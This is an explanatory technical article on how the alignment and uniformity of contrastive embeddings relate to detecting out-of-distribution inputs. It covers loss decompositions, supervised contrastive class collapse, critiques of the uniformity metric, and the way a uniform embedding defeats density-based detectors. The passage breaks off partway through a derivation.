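# Alignment and Uniformity of Embeddings and the Detection of Unfamiliar Inputs

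## What do alignment, uniformity and novelty detection mean?

Alignment and uniformity are two properties of the vectors that a neural network computes from its inputs. Alignment means that inputs that should match, such as two crops of the same photograph, receive nearby vectors. Uniformity means that the vectors for the training data spread evenly over the available space. Wang and Isola (2020) proposed these properties in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere* to explain why contrastive learning, which trains a network by comparing examples, produces features that classify images so well.

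Novelty detection means identifying inputs that are unlike the training data. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs will label a fox as one or the other, often with high confidence, and a detector should flag the fox instead. Many detectors do this by measuring how far the new input's vector lies from the vectors of the training data, so how training arranges those vectors affects which inputs the detector can flag.

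### Embeddings and the unit hypersphere

An input's embedding is the vector that a network assigns to it. In practice, this vector comes from one of the last layers and has a few hundred or a few thousand entries. Embeddings are useful because their relative positions reflect how similar the inputs are. For example, a good network puts two photographs of trucks closer together than a photograph of a truck and one of a frog.

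An embedding has a length and a direction. Contrastive methods usually divide the vector by its length and keep only the direction, so that every embedding lies on the unit hypersphere, the set of all vectors of length one in a space of *d* dimensions:

$$S^{d-1} = \{\, z \in \mathbb{R}^d : \|z\| = 1 \,\}$$

In two dimensions the sphere is a circle, and in three it is the surface of a ball. Wang and Isola give several reasons for fixing the length of embeddings. Contrastive losses turn dot products between embeddings into probabilities, and if lengths could vary, a network could make those probabilities arbitrarily sharp by scaling up every vector, without learning anything about the images. Fixed lengths also make training more stable. Finally, a tight cluster on a sphere forms a cap, which a single flat cut can separate from everything else, whereas no such cut exists for a cluster surrounded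 by others in ordinary space.

For two vectors of length one, the dot product equals the cosine of the angle between them, which is their cosine similarity. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 at a right angle and −1 when they are opposite. Straight-line distance carries the same information, because

$$\|u - v\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos\theta .$$

When two unit-length embeddings are 60 degrees apart, for instance, their cosine is 0.5 and the distance between them is 1. Ranking neighbours by angle or by distance gives the same order. Ming, Sun and colleagues (2022) rely on this equivalence in *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* when they swap one measure for the other.

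### Contrastive training

Contrastive training in its original form needs no labels. It takes a batch of *N* images and makes two randomly altered copies of each, by cropping, flipping or changing the colours. Each of the 2*N* copies in turn is the anchor, the other copy of the same image is its positive, and the remaining 2*N* − 2 copies are its negatives. The loss is small when the anchor lies much closer to its positive than to its negatives, so training pulls positive pairs together, which produces alignment, and pushes everything else apart, which produces uniformity. Wang and Isola proved that with unlimited negatives the loss splits into exactly these two parts.

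Wang and Isola also illustrated the effect with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, frogs and trucks. They used three networks to map the images to points on a circle. One was untrained, one had learned to predict the labels, and one was contrastive. The contrastive network spread the images most evenly around the circle and kept the two copies of each photograph close together.

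The loss divides each similarity by a number called the temperature, which affects how strongly it pushes each negative away from the anchor. It then weights each negative by the exponential of the result. Suppose one negative has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the anchor and another has 0.5. At a temperature of 0.1, the closer negative gets about 55 times the weight of the other; at 0.5, it gets about 2.2 times. Low temperatures therefore concentrate the repulsion on the closest negatives. *TeMo* (2026), a training method that adjusts the temperature for each pair, uses low values to spread the embeddings out and high values to keep similar examples near each other.

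A contrastive network has a backbone, which is its main part, and a projection head, a small network on top of it. The loss is applied to the head's output, but the features people go on to use come from the backbone. *Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues, 2020) uses a backbone that outputs 2,048 numbers and a head that reduces them to 128, then discards the head after training. *Learning and Evaluating Representations for Deep One-Class Classification* (Sohn, Li and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier findings that this helps because the layer nearest the loss specialises in the training task and loses other information about the data. A network therefore has two candidate embeddings, and the loss shapes the head's output more directly than the backbone's.

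The label-free version is called instance discrimination because it treats every image as its own category. The embeddings of two different frogs therefore repel each other just as those of a frog and a truck do. Khosla and colleagues introduced the supervised contrastive loss, or SupCon, which counts all examples of the anchor's class as positives. In a batch of 1,024 images from ten equally common classes, instance discrimination gives each anchor one positive and 2,046 negatives, while SupCon gives it roughly 200 positives and 1,840 negatives. With SupCon, each class gathers into a cluster, and only different classes repel. Compactness is how tightly the embeddings of one class gather around their mean direction, and dispersion is how far apart the mean directions of different classes are.

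### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

Inputs from the training distribution are called in-distribution (ID), and unfamiliar inputs from outside it are called out-of-distribution (OOD). Anomaly detection, novelty detection, open-set recognition and OOD detection are closely related problems. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) complain in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* that separate groups of researchers studied them with little contact. For embeddings, the most important difference between these problems is the number of normal classes.

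In the one-class setting, all training data belong to a single normal class. For example, a factory may have thousands of pictures of good parts and want to detect defective ones. Sohn and colleagues simulate this with CIFAR-10 by training on one class, testing whether the detector flags images from the other nine, and repeating the process for each class. SupCon doesn't help here because all the training images share one label, which leaves no negatives to push away. Contrastive methods therefore fall back on instance discrimination.

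In the many-class setting, the training data have several labels, and the network has to classify familiar inputs as well as flag unfamiliar ones. For example, a researcher might train on all ten CIFAR-10 classes and use photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset as the unfamiliar inputs. An unfamiliar input can now land between two clusters, where it is easy to mistake for a member of either.

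Researchers also sort OOD inputs by difficulty. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, defines near-OOD inputs as those close to the boundary of the training set and far-OOD inputs as those well beyond it. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the usual near-OOD test is CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of photograph but a hundred other classes. Far-OOD tests include close-ups of textures and the handwritten digits of MNIST. Researchers mostly make these assignments by convention, but Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, based theirs on distances between the embeddings of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. They sorted the datasets into three groups. SVHN fell in the middle group for networks trained on CIFAR and in the far group for networks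 trained on TinyImageNet, a cut-down version of the ImageNet photograph collection.

### Measuring a detector

A detector computes a score for each input and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold. Here a higher score means a more unfamiliar input, though many papers use the opposite sign. Practitioners usually set the threshold using only ID data, so that 95% of familiar inputs score below it. An alternative is to train a second network to recognise OOD examples, but Valdenegro-Toro warns that such a network does well on the kind of OOD data it was trained on and fails on other kinds.

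The two most common measures in the literature are AUROC and FPR95. AUROC is the probability that a random OOD input scores as more unfamiliar than a random ID input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as familiar when it accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better.

Suppose a detector scores twenty ID inputs: ten get 0.1, nine get 0.3 and one gets 0.7. Four OOD inputs get 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. If the detector accepts every score up to and including 0.3, it accepts nineteen of the twenty ID inputs (95%) and one of the four OOD inputs, so FPR95 is 25%. AUROC is the fraction of the 80 possible pairs of one OOD and one ID input in which the OOD input scores higher. The four OOD inputs outscore 10, 19, 20 and 20 ID inputs, so AUROC is 69/80, or about 0.86.

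Now suppose two familiar inputs are unusual, so the 0.7 becomes 0.95 and one of the 0.3s becomes 0.85. Keeping nineteen ID inputs requires raising the threshold to 0.85, which also accepts three of the four OOD inputs. FPR95 rises to 75%, while AUROC falls only to 0.81. Because a few unusual ID images can raise FPR95 sharply while barely changing AUROC, it is a good idea to look at both.

A detector with a high AUROC can also still be wrong about individual inputs. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on MNIST digits and tested it on pictures of clothing. The AUROC was 0.97, but the network still made confident predictions for some of the clothing pictures.

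Far-OOD inputs aren't always easy to detect either. An input that looks very different from the training data to a person can still be close to it in the network's representation. *AOE* (2026) reports results for the standard baseline, which scores an input by the network's highest class probability. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC is 88.0% for near-OOD inputs and 90.7% for far-OOD ones, but on CIFAR-100 it is 80.3% for near-OOD and only 77.8% for far-OOD. The breakdown in *RankOOD* (2025) shows that a network trained on CIFAR-100 is worse at rejecting handwritten digits (76.1%) than CIFAR-10 photographs (78.5%).

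### Four scores

Four scores recur in work on embeddings. Write *z* for the embedding of the new input and *z*₁, …, *z*ₙ for the training embeddings.

The simplest is the distance to the *k*-th nearest training embedding,

$$s_{\text{kNN}}(z) = \| z - z_{(k)} \| ,$$

where *z*₍ₖ₎ is the *k*-th closest of the training embeddings. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, apply it to unit-length features, with *k* = 50 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100. A *k* above one guards against a stray training image that happens to lie near the newcomer. The score assumes nothing about the shape of the training data.

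A kernel density estimate (KDE) lets every training embedding contribute, with the close ones counting most. Sohn and colleagues use it in the one-class setting. With the sign turned so that high means unfamiliar, it reads

$$s_{\text{KDE}}(z) = -\frac{1}{\gamma} \log \sum_{i=1}^{n} \exp\left(-\gamma \|z - z_i\|^2\right).$$

The constant γ sets how local the estimate is. When γ is very large, the score approaches the squared distance to the nearest training embedding. When γ is very small, the score ranks inputs by their average squared distance to the training set.

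The Mahalanobis distance summarises each class by its mean *μ*_c and describes the spread around the means with one shared covariance matrix Σ:

$$s_{\text{Maha}}(z) = \min_c \,(z - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu_c).$$

The Mahalanobis score gives more weight to a deviation in a direction along which the classes vary little. Lee and colleagues (2018) introduced it for OOD detection in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. The score assumes that each class is a Gaussian cloud of the same shape, which is often false. Sun and colleagues' embeddings, for example, failed a normality test. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, attributed much of the problem to vector length. Lee and colleagues had used raw features. In some networks, long raw feature vectors score as unfamiliar and short ones as familiar, whatever inputs produced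 them, so the score fails to flag plain black images, which tend to produce short vectors. Scaling the features to length one before fitting the means and covariance improved detection consistently across 44 networks.

The last score keeps only the angle to the nearest class mean:

$$s_{\cos}(z) = 1 - \max_c \cos(\mu_c, z).$$

In *A Cosine Similarity-based Method for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) compared a score based on class means with one based on the angle to the classifier's weight vector for each class. On one CIFAR-100 network, replacing the weight vectors with class means raised AUROC from 75.0% to 89.1%. *Prototype Fusion* (2026) still uses the class-mean score, averaging it over several layers of a network.

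### Information against empty space

All of these scores depend on unfamiliar inputs landing away from familiar ones, which requires empty space on the sphere. A uniform spread leaves no such space. Wang and Isola valued uniformity because it serves to "preserve maximal information", with the network using the whole sphere to keep different images distinguishable. In the same year, Sohn and colleagues argued that uniformity is a defect when there is one normal class, because every outlier on an evenly covered sphere is close to a familiar input. They wanted the familiar inputs in a compact region with a clear boundary.

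So the pressure that makes features good for classification might make them bad for detection. But a detector also needs information. If a network has discarded the information that distinguishes foxes from dogs, it will place a fox among the dogs, no matter how much of the sphere around them is empty.

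## How does a contrastive loss split into alignment and uniformity?

A contrastive loss is the negative logarithm of a fraction, and the logarithm turns the fraction into a sum of two terms. The first depends only on positive pairs, while the second depends mostly on negatives and, with enough of them, only on the overall distribution of the embeddings. Wang and Isola proved that the first term is smallest when the two embeddings in each positive pair are identical, and that the second is smallest when the embeddings are spread evenly over the hypersphere.

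### From one loss to two terms

Write *f*(*x*) for the unit-length embedding of an input *x*, and τ for the temperature. Training draws a positive pair (*x*, *y*) and *M* negatives at random from the training distribution. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \frac{e^{f(x)^\top f(y)/\tau}}{e^{f(x)^\top f(y)/\tau} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{f(x_i^-)^\top f(x)/\tau}}\right].$$

Splitting the logarithm gives

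$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\frac{f(x)^\top f(y)}{\tau}\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(e^{f(x)^\top f(y)/\tau} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{f(x_i^-)^\top f(x)/\tau}\right)\right].$$

The second term still contains the positive pair, but the positive's share of the sum shrinks as the number of negatives, *M*, grows. Suppose the positive coincides with the anchor and every negative lies at a right angle to it. At a temperature of 0.5, the positive contributes e² ≈ 7.4 to the sum and each negative contributes 1. The positive then accounts for 42% of the sum with ten negatives, but only about 0.01% with the 65,536 used in MoCo (Momentum Contrast), a method that draws its negatives from a queue of earlier embeddings.

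Now subtract log *M*, which doesn't depend on the network. What remains inside the logarithm is an average over the negatives, and by the law of large numbers it approaches its expected value. The limit is

$$\lim_{M \to \infty} (\mathcal{L} - \log M) = -\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[f(x)^\top f(y)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\log \mathbb{E}_{x^-}\left[e^{f(x^-)^\top f(x)/\tau}\right]\right].$$

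The gap between the loss and this limit shrinks at least as fast as 1/√*M*, but the constant in the proof grows exponentially as the temperature falls. In the example above, lowering the temperature to 0.07 raises the positive's contribution to about 1.6 million, which is 96% of the sum even with 65,536 negatives. Practitioners train at temperatures this low. The limit therefore describes the two pressures in training better than the exact value of the loss.

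For unit vectors, a larger dot product means a smaller distance. The first term is therefore smallest exactly when both members of every positive pair have the same embedding, which Wang and Isola call perfect alignment.

The second term is the average logarithm of the crowding at the training embeddings, where the crowding at a point *u* on the sphere is the average of e^(*u*·*v*/τ) over all training embeddings *v*. Wang and Isola first show that some distribution minimises this term. Under any such distribution, the crowding must be the same at almost every occupied point, because otherwise shifting a little probability from one region to another would lower the term. The average of the crowding's logarithm then equals the logarithm of its average, so the problem reduces to minimising the average of e^(*u*·*v*/τ) over random pairs of embeddings, which only the uniform distribution does.

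For a single negative, Wang and Isola proved the weaker result that if an encoder (the network that computes the embeddings) can achieve perfect alignment and perfect uniformity at once, then the encoders that do so are exactly the ones that minimise the loss.

### Measuring the two properties

Wang and Isola turned each property into a loss that a researcher can compute for any encoder:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\|f(x) - f(y)\|^{\alpha}\right], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{uniform}} = \log \mathbb{E}_{x,x'}\left[e^{-t\|f(x)-f(x')\|^2}\right].$$

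The usual settings are α = 2 and *t* = 2. Here (*x*, *y*) is a positive pair, and *x* and *x*′ are independent draws from the data. Lower values are better for both losses, so a more negative L_uniform means a more even spread.

With α = 2, L_align matches the first term of the limit up to constants. L_uniform differs slightly from the second term because it averages over all pairs and then takes one logarithm, instead of taking one for each anchor. This makes it simpler to compute and leaves the minimiser unchanged. The constant *t* corresponds to 1/(2τ), so *t* = 2 matches a temperature of 0.25.

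The exponential inside L_uniform is a Gaussian kernel, which equals 1 when two embeddings coincide and falls towards 0 as they separate. The average dot product between random pairs would be simpler, but it cannot distinguish an even spread from any other arrangement whose mean is zero, because it equals the squared length of the mean embedding. For example, if half the images are at the north pole of the sphere and half are at the south pole, the average dot product is 0, although the embedding records only one bit about each image.

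The Gaussian kernel separates these cases because its exponential, written as a power series, contains every power of the dot product, and only the uniform distribution minimises the averages of all those powers together. At *t* = 2, the two poles score −0.69 in any number of dimensions, while an even spread scores about −1.6 on a circle and −3.94 in 128 dimensions.

L_uniform is 0 when all inputs share one embedding, and its lower limit approaches −2*t* as the dimension grows. A score close to −4 at *t* = 2 means that most pairs of embeddings are nearly at right angles, as random directions in a high-dimensional space usually are. *On the Similarities of Embeddings in Contrastive Learning* (2025) relates L_uniform to the mean and variance of the similarities between negatives. A high mean indicates poor separation, and a high variance indicates that some negatives are unusually close while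 others are far apart. When the similarities are small, L_uniform at *t* = 2 is roughly −4 plus four times their mean plus eight times their variance. An even spread in 128 dimensions has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1/128, which gives −3.94.

### Uniformity as an entropy estimate

The second term of the limit is also related to entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. On a sphere, the uniform distribution has the highest entropy. To estimate entropy from a finite set of embeddings, one can place a smooth bump on each embedding, add the bumps to get a density, and take the negative of the average log density over the embeddings.

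On a sphere, the natural bump is the von Mises–Fisher distribution, the counterpart of a Gaussian. Its density at *u* is proportional to e^(κ*u*·*v*), where *v* is the centre and κ controls how narrow the bump is. With κ = 1/τ, the density built from these bumps equals the crowding defined earlier, up to a constant factor. Write *U*(*z*) for the crowding at an embedding *z*. For *N* training embeddings *z*₁, …, *z*_N, the second term is then

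$$\frac{\log U(z_1) + \dots + \log U(z_N)}{N} = \log Z - \hat{H},$$

where Ĥ is the entropy estimate and *Z* is the constant that makes each bump integrate to one. Minimising the term maximises the estimated entropy. The embedding is a deterministic function of the input, so Ĥ also estimates the mutual information between the two, meaning how much the embedding reveals about the input. This is the formal content of the claim that uniformity preserves information.

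On the unit sphere, a Gaussian kernel and a von Mises–Fisher kernel differ only by a constant factor, so a KDE detector with γ = 1/(2τ) scores an input by the same density estimate that appears in the loss. Training lowers this density at the training embeddings, where it must be high for the detector to work.

An older account of contrastive learning is that the loss is a bound on the mutual information between the embeddings of the two positives, and that training works by raising that information. Wang and Isola cite earlier evidence against this account, which showed that optimising a tighter bound can produce worse features. Alignment also requires more than shared information, since two embeddings on opposite sides of the sphere can be perfectly predictable from each other without being aligned.

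### When the ideal is out of reach

No encoder can achieve both properties perfectly on a finite dataset. Perfect alignment gives all altered copies of an image the same embedding, so 50,000 images yield at most 50,000 points, and a finite set of points can't cover a sphere uniformly. Perfect uniformity can be impossible even without alignment, for example when the data vary in fewer dimensions than the sphere has. Wang and Isola show that perfectly uniform encoders exist if the data have a bounded density and the input has at least as many dimensions as the surface of the sphere.

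Their theorem therefore describes ideal alignment and ideal uniformity, but not the best compromise between them for a real dataset. Training in batches complicates this compromise further. *On the Similarities of Embeddings in Contrastive Learning* shows that embeddings that minimise the loss over fixed small batches differ from those that minimise it over the whole dataset. If two images never appear in the same batch, the loss does not push them apart.

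### The experiments of 2020

Wang and Isola then tested whether the two properties accompany useful features. They trained 306 encoders on STL-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes, varying the loss, temperature, batch size, embedding dimension and length of training. For each encoder, they measured L_align and L_uniform on held-out images and trained a linear classifier on the embeddings. The most accurate encoders had low values of both. The same trend appeared in 64 encoders for predicting depth in indoor scenes, 45 for a hundred-class subset of ImageNet and 108 for sentences from books. They tested the sentence encoders on classifying reviews as positive or negative.

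They also trained encoders on a weighted sum of L_align and L_uniform, with no contrastive loss. If the contrastive loss works by promoting alignment and uniformity, optimising them directly should do about as well.

| Task | Best contrastive loss | Best alignment plus uniformity |
|---|---|---|
| STL-10, accuracy | 80.46% | 81.15% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes, accuracy | 72.80% | 74.60% |
| ImageNet, all classes, accuracy | 67.5% | 67.69% |
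| Indoor depth, squared error (lower is better) | 0.7024 | 0.7014 |
| Film reviews, accuracy | 77.51% | 73.76% |
| Product reviews, accuracy | 83.86% | 80.95% |

The direct losses matched or slightly beat the contrastive loss on images but scored three or four points lower on text, so the two metrics don't capture everything the contrastive loss does for text. The advantage on images was larger in small batches. With 16 positive pairs per batch on STL-10, the direct losses with equal weights reached 74.7%, while the contrastive loss reached 69.6% at a temperature of 0.5 and 70.5% at 0.07. Small batches contain few negatives, so the contrastive loss should be furthest from its limit there.

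In another series of experiments on STL-10, Wang and Isola varied the relative weight of the two losses. Accuracy fell when either loss had too much weight, but the exact balance mattered little as long as neither weight was more than about four times the other. With a very large weight on alignment, the encoder gave every image the same embedding, which aligns all positive pairs perfectly but makes it impossible to tell images apart.

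A correlation across encoders could have some other cause, so Wang and Isola also ran an experiment. They took an encoder trained at a poor temperature (2.5) and continued training it on alignment alone, uniformity alone, or both. Training on only one property improved that property but worsened the other, as well as accuracy. Accuracy rose steadily only when they trained on both. They describe this as a causal effect, and it is better evidence than the correlation, although all three runs began from one encoder on one dataset.

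These tests measured classification or depth prediction, and none measured detection of unfamiliar inputs. A linear classifier only has to separate the known classes, so its accuracy doesn't depend on where the encoder would put a photograph from a new class.

### Adding labels

Labels change which pairs count as positive. For an anchor *i*, let *P*(*i*) be the other examples of its class in the batch. The supervised contrastive loss of Khosla and colleagues is

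$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SupCon}} = \sum_i \frac{-1}{|P(i)|} \sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{e^{z_i^\top z_p/\tau}}{\sum_{a \neq i} e^{z_i^\top z_a/\tau}}.$$

The supervised contrastive loss splits the same way. The alignment term is the negative average similarity between the anchor and its class, so it applies to entire classes instead of two copies of one image. The uniformity term is the logarithm of a sum over the whole batch.

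The sum in the denominator includes the anchor's own class, so the loss contains some repulsion between members of a class. Each example's share of the sum is its exponential divided by the total. The gradient moves the anchor towards a positive whose share is below 1/|*P*(*i*)| and away from one whose share is above it. Negatives always make up part of the sum, so when a class has gathered at one point, its positives have equal shares, each below 1/|*P*(*i*)|, and the attraction continues.

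Khosla and colleagues also tried averaging over the positives inside the logarithm. This reduced ImageNet accuracy from 78.7% to 67.4%. They suggest that it makes training more sensitive to bias among the positives in a batch, because the factor 1/|*P*(*i*)| then only adds a constant to the loss, so it no longer affects the gradient.

Graf, Hofer and colleagues (2021) proved in *Dissecting Supervised Contrastive Learning* that the supervised loss on a finite training set reaches its minimum if and only if all training examples of a class share one embedding (class collapse) and these class embeddings form a regular simplex centred on the origin. The points of a regular simplex are all equally far from one another, as in two opposite points, an equilateral triangle or a regular tetrahedron.

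The angle between classes follows from the fact that the vertices of the simplex sum to zero. If *K* unit vectors sum to zero and every pair has the same cosine *c*, then

$$0 = \Big\|\sum_k \mu_k\Big\|^2 = K + K(K-1)\,c, \qquad \text{so} \qquad c = -\frac{1}{K-1}.$$

With ten classes, the cosine is −0.11 and the angle is about 96 degrees. With a hundred classes, the cosine is −0.01 and the angle is just under 91 degrees.

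This result isn't obvious, because the best arrangement for one batch depends on how many examples of each class it contains, so no arrangement minimises the loss on every batch at once. Graf and colleagues had to group the batches by their label counts and show that the conflicts cancel. They checked the result on a toy problem with twelve points on a circle, three classes and all 167,960 possible batches of nine. Numerical optimisation reached a loss of 12.12016, against a predicted minimum of 12.12015.

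The proof assumes classes of equal size, a network flexible enough to place each training example anywhere, and at most one more class than the embedding has dimensions. Khosla and colleagues' ImageNet setup breaks the last condition because it has 1,000 classes and a projection head that outputs 128 numbers. A simplex with 1,000 vertices doesn't fit in 128 dimensions, and the best arrangement that does fit is much harder to find.

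Real networks come close to the predicted optimum. On CIFAR-10, Graf and colleagues measured a loss of 824.731 after 100,000 training steps and 824.523 after 500,000, against a minimum of 824.487. The training examples gathered tightly around their class means, but the class means did not reach the simplex angle. This was because Graf and colleagues had removed the projection head and applied the loss to the backbone, whose last operation sets negative numbers to zero. Two vectors without negative entries can't be more than 90 degrees apart. This limit matters for ten classes, whose means need to be 96 degrees apart, but barely matters for a hundred.

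In the same paper, Graf and colleagues proved that the standard cross-entropy loss for classifiers is also minimized when the classes collapse to the vertices of a simplex, provided that the lengths of the embeddings and weights are limited. In their experiments, the supervised contrastive loss got closer to this arrangement than cross-entropy did.

*A Unified Geometric Framework for Weighted Contrastive Learning* (2026) extends the theorem to classes of unequal size, provided there are no more classes than dimensions. The optimum is still collapsed at every temperature, but the angle between two classes depends on how many examples each has. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (2023) finds that minimising the supervised loss need not cause collapse, although the simplest minimisers do collapse. During training, the networks first learned features that distinguish subclasses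 and later lost them. The paper conjectures that gradient descent leads to collapse because it favours simple solutions.

How far a network collapses also depends on the settings practitioners choose. *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) derives how much variation within classes remains at the optimum and gives guidelines for keeping it above zero. Its measurements on synthetic and real data match the formulas. Whether the remaining variation helps a detector is a separate question.

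### What the uniformity score misses

L_uniform was designed for training without labels, and it becomes hard to interpret once the embeddings form classes. Take *C* classes of equal size. Two random examples share a class with probability 1/*C*, so the mean kernel value is

$$e^{\mathcal{L}_{\text{uniform}}} = \frac{1}{C}\,W + \left(1 - \frac{1}{C}\right) B,$$

where *W* is the mean for pairs within a class and *B* is the mean for pairs from different classes. When the classes have collapsed onto a simplex, *W* = 1. The squared distance between any two classes is 2*C*/(*C* − 1), so at *t* = 2

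$$B = e^{-4C/(C-1)}.$$

For ten classes, *B* is 0.0117, the mean kernel value is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0117 ≈ 0.111, and the score is −2.20. For a hundred classes, *B* is 0.0176, the mean is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0176 ≈ 0.027, and the score is −3.60. The second score is not far from the −3.94 of a perfectly even spread in 128 dimensions, even though the embedding consists of only a hundred points and the rest of the sphere is empty.

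The score also changes little when the classes loosen. If the cosine between two members of a class drops from 1 to 0.9, the score moves from −2.2 to about −2.5 for ten classes, and only from −3.6 to about −3.7 for a hundred. The within-class part has a weight of 1/*C*, so with many classes the score mostly depends on how the class means are arranged. Comparing L_uniform with detection performance on CIFAR-100 would therefore provide a lot of information about the effect of dispersion but very little about that of compactness.

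Measurements of real encoders show how misleading this can be. *Rethinking The Uniformity Metric in Self-Supervised Learning* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports the scores of several methods that train without labels. The table compares some of its CIFAR-100 results with the calculated values.

| Embedding | L_uniform at *t* = 2 |
|---|---|
| Every input at one point | 0 |
| Ten collapsed classes on a simplex | −2.20 |
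| BYOL, which trains without negatives (Fang and colleagues) | −2.87 |
| A hundred collapsed classes on a simplex | −3.60 |
| MoCo v2, a form of instance discrimination (Fang and colleagues) | −3.60 |
| SimCLR, another form of instance discrimination (Fang and colleagues) | −3.75 |
| Perfectly even spread, 128 dimensions | −3.94 |

MoCo v2, which spreads individual images apart, has the same score as an embedding made up of a hundred points. A detector based on distances would behave very differently on the two embeddings.

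*A Tale of Two Classes* (2025), which studies data with two unequal classes, makes the related criticism that alignment and uniformity are weak measures of whether the classes are separable, because they compare individual samples and ignore their labels. The paper proposes two replacements that compare distances within and between classes.

Fang and colleagues have another objection to the metric, which also applies without labels. They say a measure of uniformity should not change when the samples are reordered or when every sample is duplicated, and should get worse when the features are duplicated or padded with zeros. They prove that L_uniform has only the first of these four properties.

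The failure on duplicated samples arises because the usual formula leaves out the distance from each embedding to itself, so duplicates add new pairs at distance zero. The failure is minor because these pairs hardly affect the average in a large sample.

The failure on padding is more serious. Adding zeros changes no distances, so it can't change the score, even though the embeddings then occupy a smaller part of the space, a problem Fang and colleagues call dimensional collapse. When they set 80% of the coordinates to zero in a simulation, the score hardly changed. The best possible score, calculated for an even spread, is −3.97 in 256 dimensions and −3.84 in a 51-dimensional subspace. The two are close because random directions are nearly at right angles in both cases. A researcher therefore can't tell from a score of −3.8 whether the encoder leaves four fifths of its dimensions unused.

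The proposed replacement is a Wasserstein distance, which measures how much one distribution would have to move to become another. This version compares the mean and covariance of the embeddings with those of a Gaussian that closely resembles the uniform distribution on the sphere. Adding this distance to the training loss of MoCo v2 raised CIFAR-100 accuracy from 60.3% to 63.7%, while adding L_uniform raised it only to 61.2%. Alignment got worse in the MoCo v2 run even as accuracy improved. For methods that already discourage redundant features, the accuracy gain was at most 0.3 points.

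The replacement also has a weakness, because it uses only the mean and covariance. If 129 classes each collapse to a vertex of a simplex in 128 dimensions, their mean is zero and their covariance is the same in every direction, as in a uniform distribution, so the Wasserstein score is perfect. L_uniform is −3.67 for this embedding and −3.94 for a uniform distribution. For data with classes, the newer metric can therefore reveal less than L_uniform. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their four properties may not fully characterise a good measure.

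L_align has drawn criticism as well. *Evaluating the Representation Space of Diffusion Models via Self-Supervised Principles* (2026) tracked it while training an image generator on CIFAR-10. L_align got steadily worse even though the generated images improved, as did a relative measure of how well the features ignore irrelevant changes. L_align measures absolute distance, which can grow just because all the features are spreading out. Embeddings on a unit sphere have fixed length, but they can still spread from a tight cap to cover more of the surface, so comparing L_align across encoders with different uniformity also calls for caution.

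Despite these problems, recent methods still train on the two properties separately. *Expanding SPHERE-JEPA* (2026) gives the usual reason for needing both, that a network can minimise the alignment part by assigning every input the same vector. The method it builds on, *SPHERE-JEPA* (2026), pulls all altered copies of an image towards their average. It tests uniformity differently, by projecting the embeddings onto single directions and comparing each histogram with the one a uniform distribution would produce. A distribution that matches in every direction must be uniform, so with enough directions this test would detect the 129 collapsed classes that pass the Wasserstein test.

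## Why would a uniform embedding hide unfamiliar inputs?

Sohn and colleagues object to uniform features because, on an evenly covered sphere, some inlier always lies "in the proximity to any outlier". They are right that density scores fail on a perfectly uniform embedding, but their explanation doesn't hold in high dimensions. Even when a density score fails, the embedding may still contain the information needed for detection.

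### The constant-density argument

Suppose the training embeddings follow the uniform distribution σ on the sphere. A detector estimates the density at a new embedding *u* by averaging a kernel *k* over the training embeddings, where *k* depends only on the angle between two vectors. With enough training embeddings, the average approaches

$$p(u) = \int_{S^{d-1}} k(u^\top v)\, d\sigma(v).$$

Now take any other point *u*′ and a rotation *R* that carries *u* to *u*′. Then

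$$p(u') = \int k\big((Ru)^\top v\big)\, d\sigma(v) = \int k\big(u^\top (R^\top v)\big)\, d\sigma(v) = p(u),$$

because rotating a uniform distribution leaves it unchanged. Every point on the sphere therefore has the same density. A constant score ties every familiar input with every unfamiliar one, and since AUROC counts a tie as half a win, it is 0.5 wherever the unfamiliar inputs land.

The other scores fail in the same way when there is one class. The distance to the *k*-th neighbour becomes constant because every cap of a given size contains the same share of the training data. The Mahalanobis score, a squared distance, equals *d* for every unit vector because the mean is zero and the covariance is the identity matrix divided by *d*. The cosine score has no mean direction to compare inputs with, since the mean is zero.

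Class labels can still make some unfamiliar inputs detectable in a uniform embedding. If the classes together cover the sphere evenly but each occupies its own region, the angle to the nearest class mean varies from point to point, so a cosine score can flag inputs that land on the borders between classes.

### How much of the sphere is empty

Sohn and colleagues' explanation is that inliers crowd every outlier. To check this, we need the share of the sphere that lies within a given angle of a point. For a uniform distribution, *SPHERE-JEPA* gives the density of a projection *t* onto any one direction as proportional to (1 − *t*²)^((*d*−3)/2). The share within 60 degrees, whose cosine is 1/2, is therefore

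$$\frac{\int_{1/2}^{1} (1-t^2)^{(d-3)/2}\, dt}{\int_{-1}^{1} (1-t^2)^{(d-3)/2}\, dt}.$$

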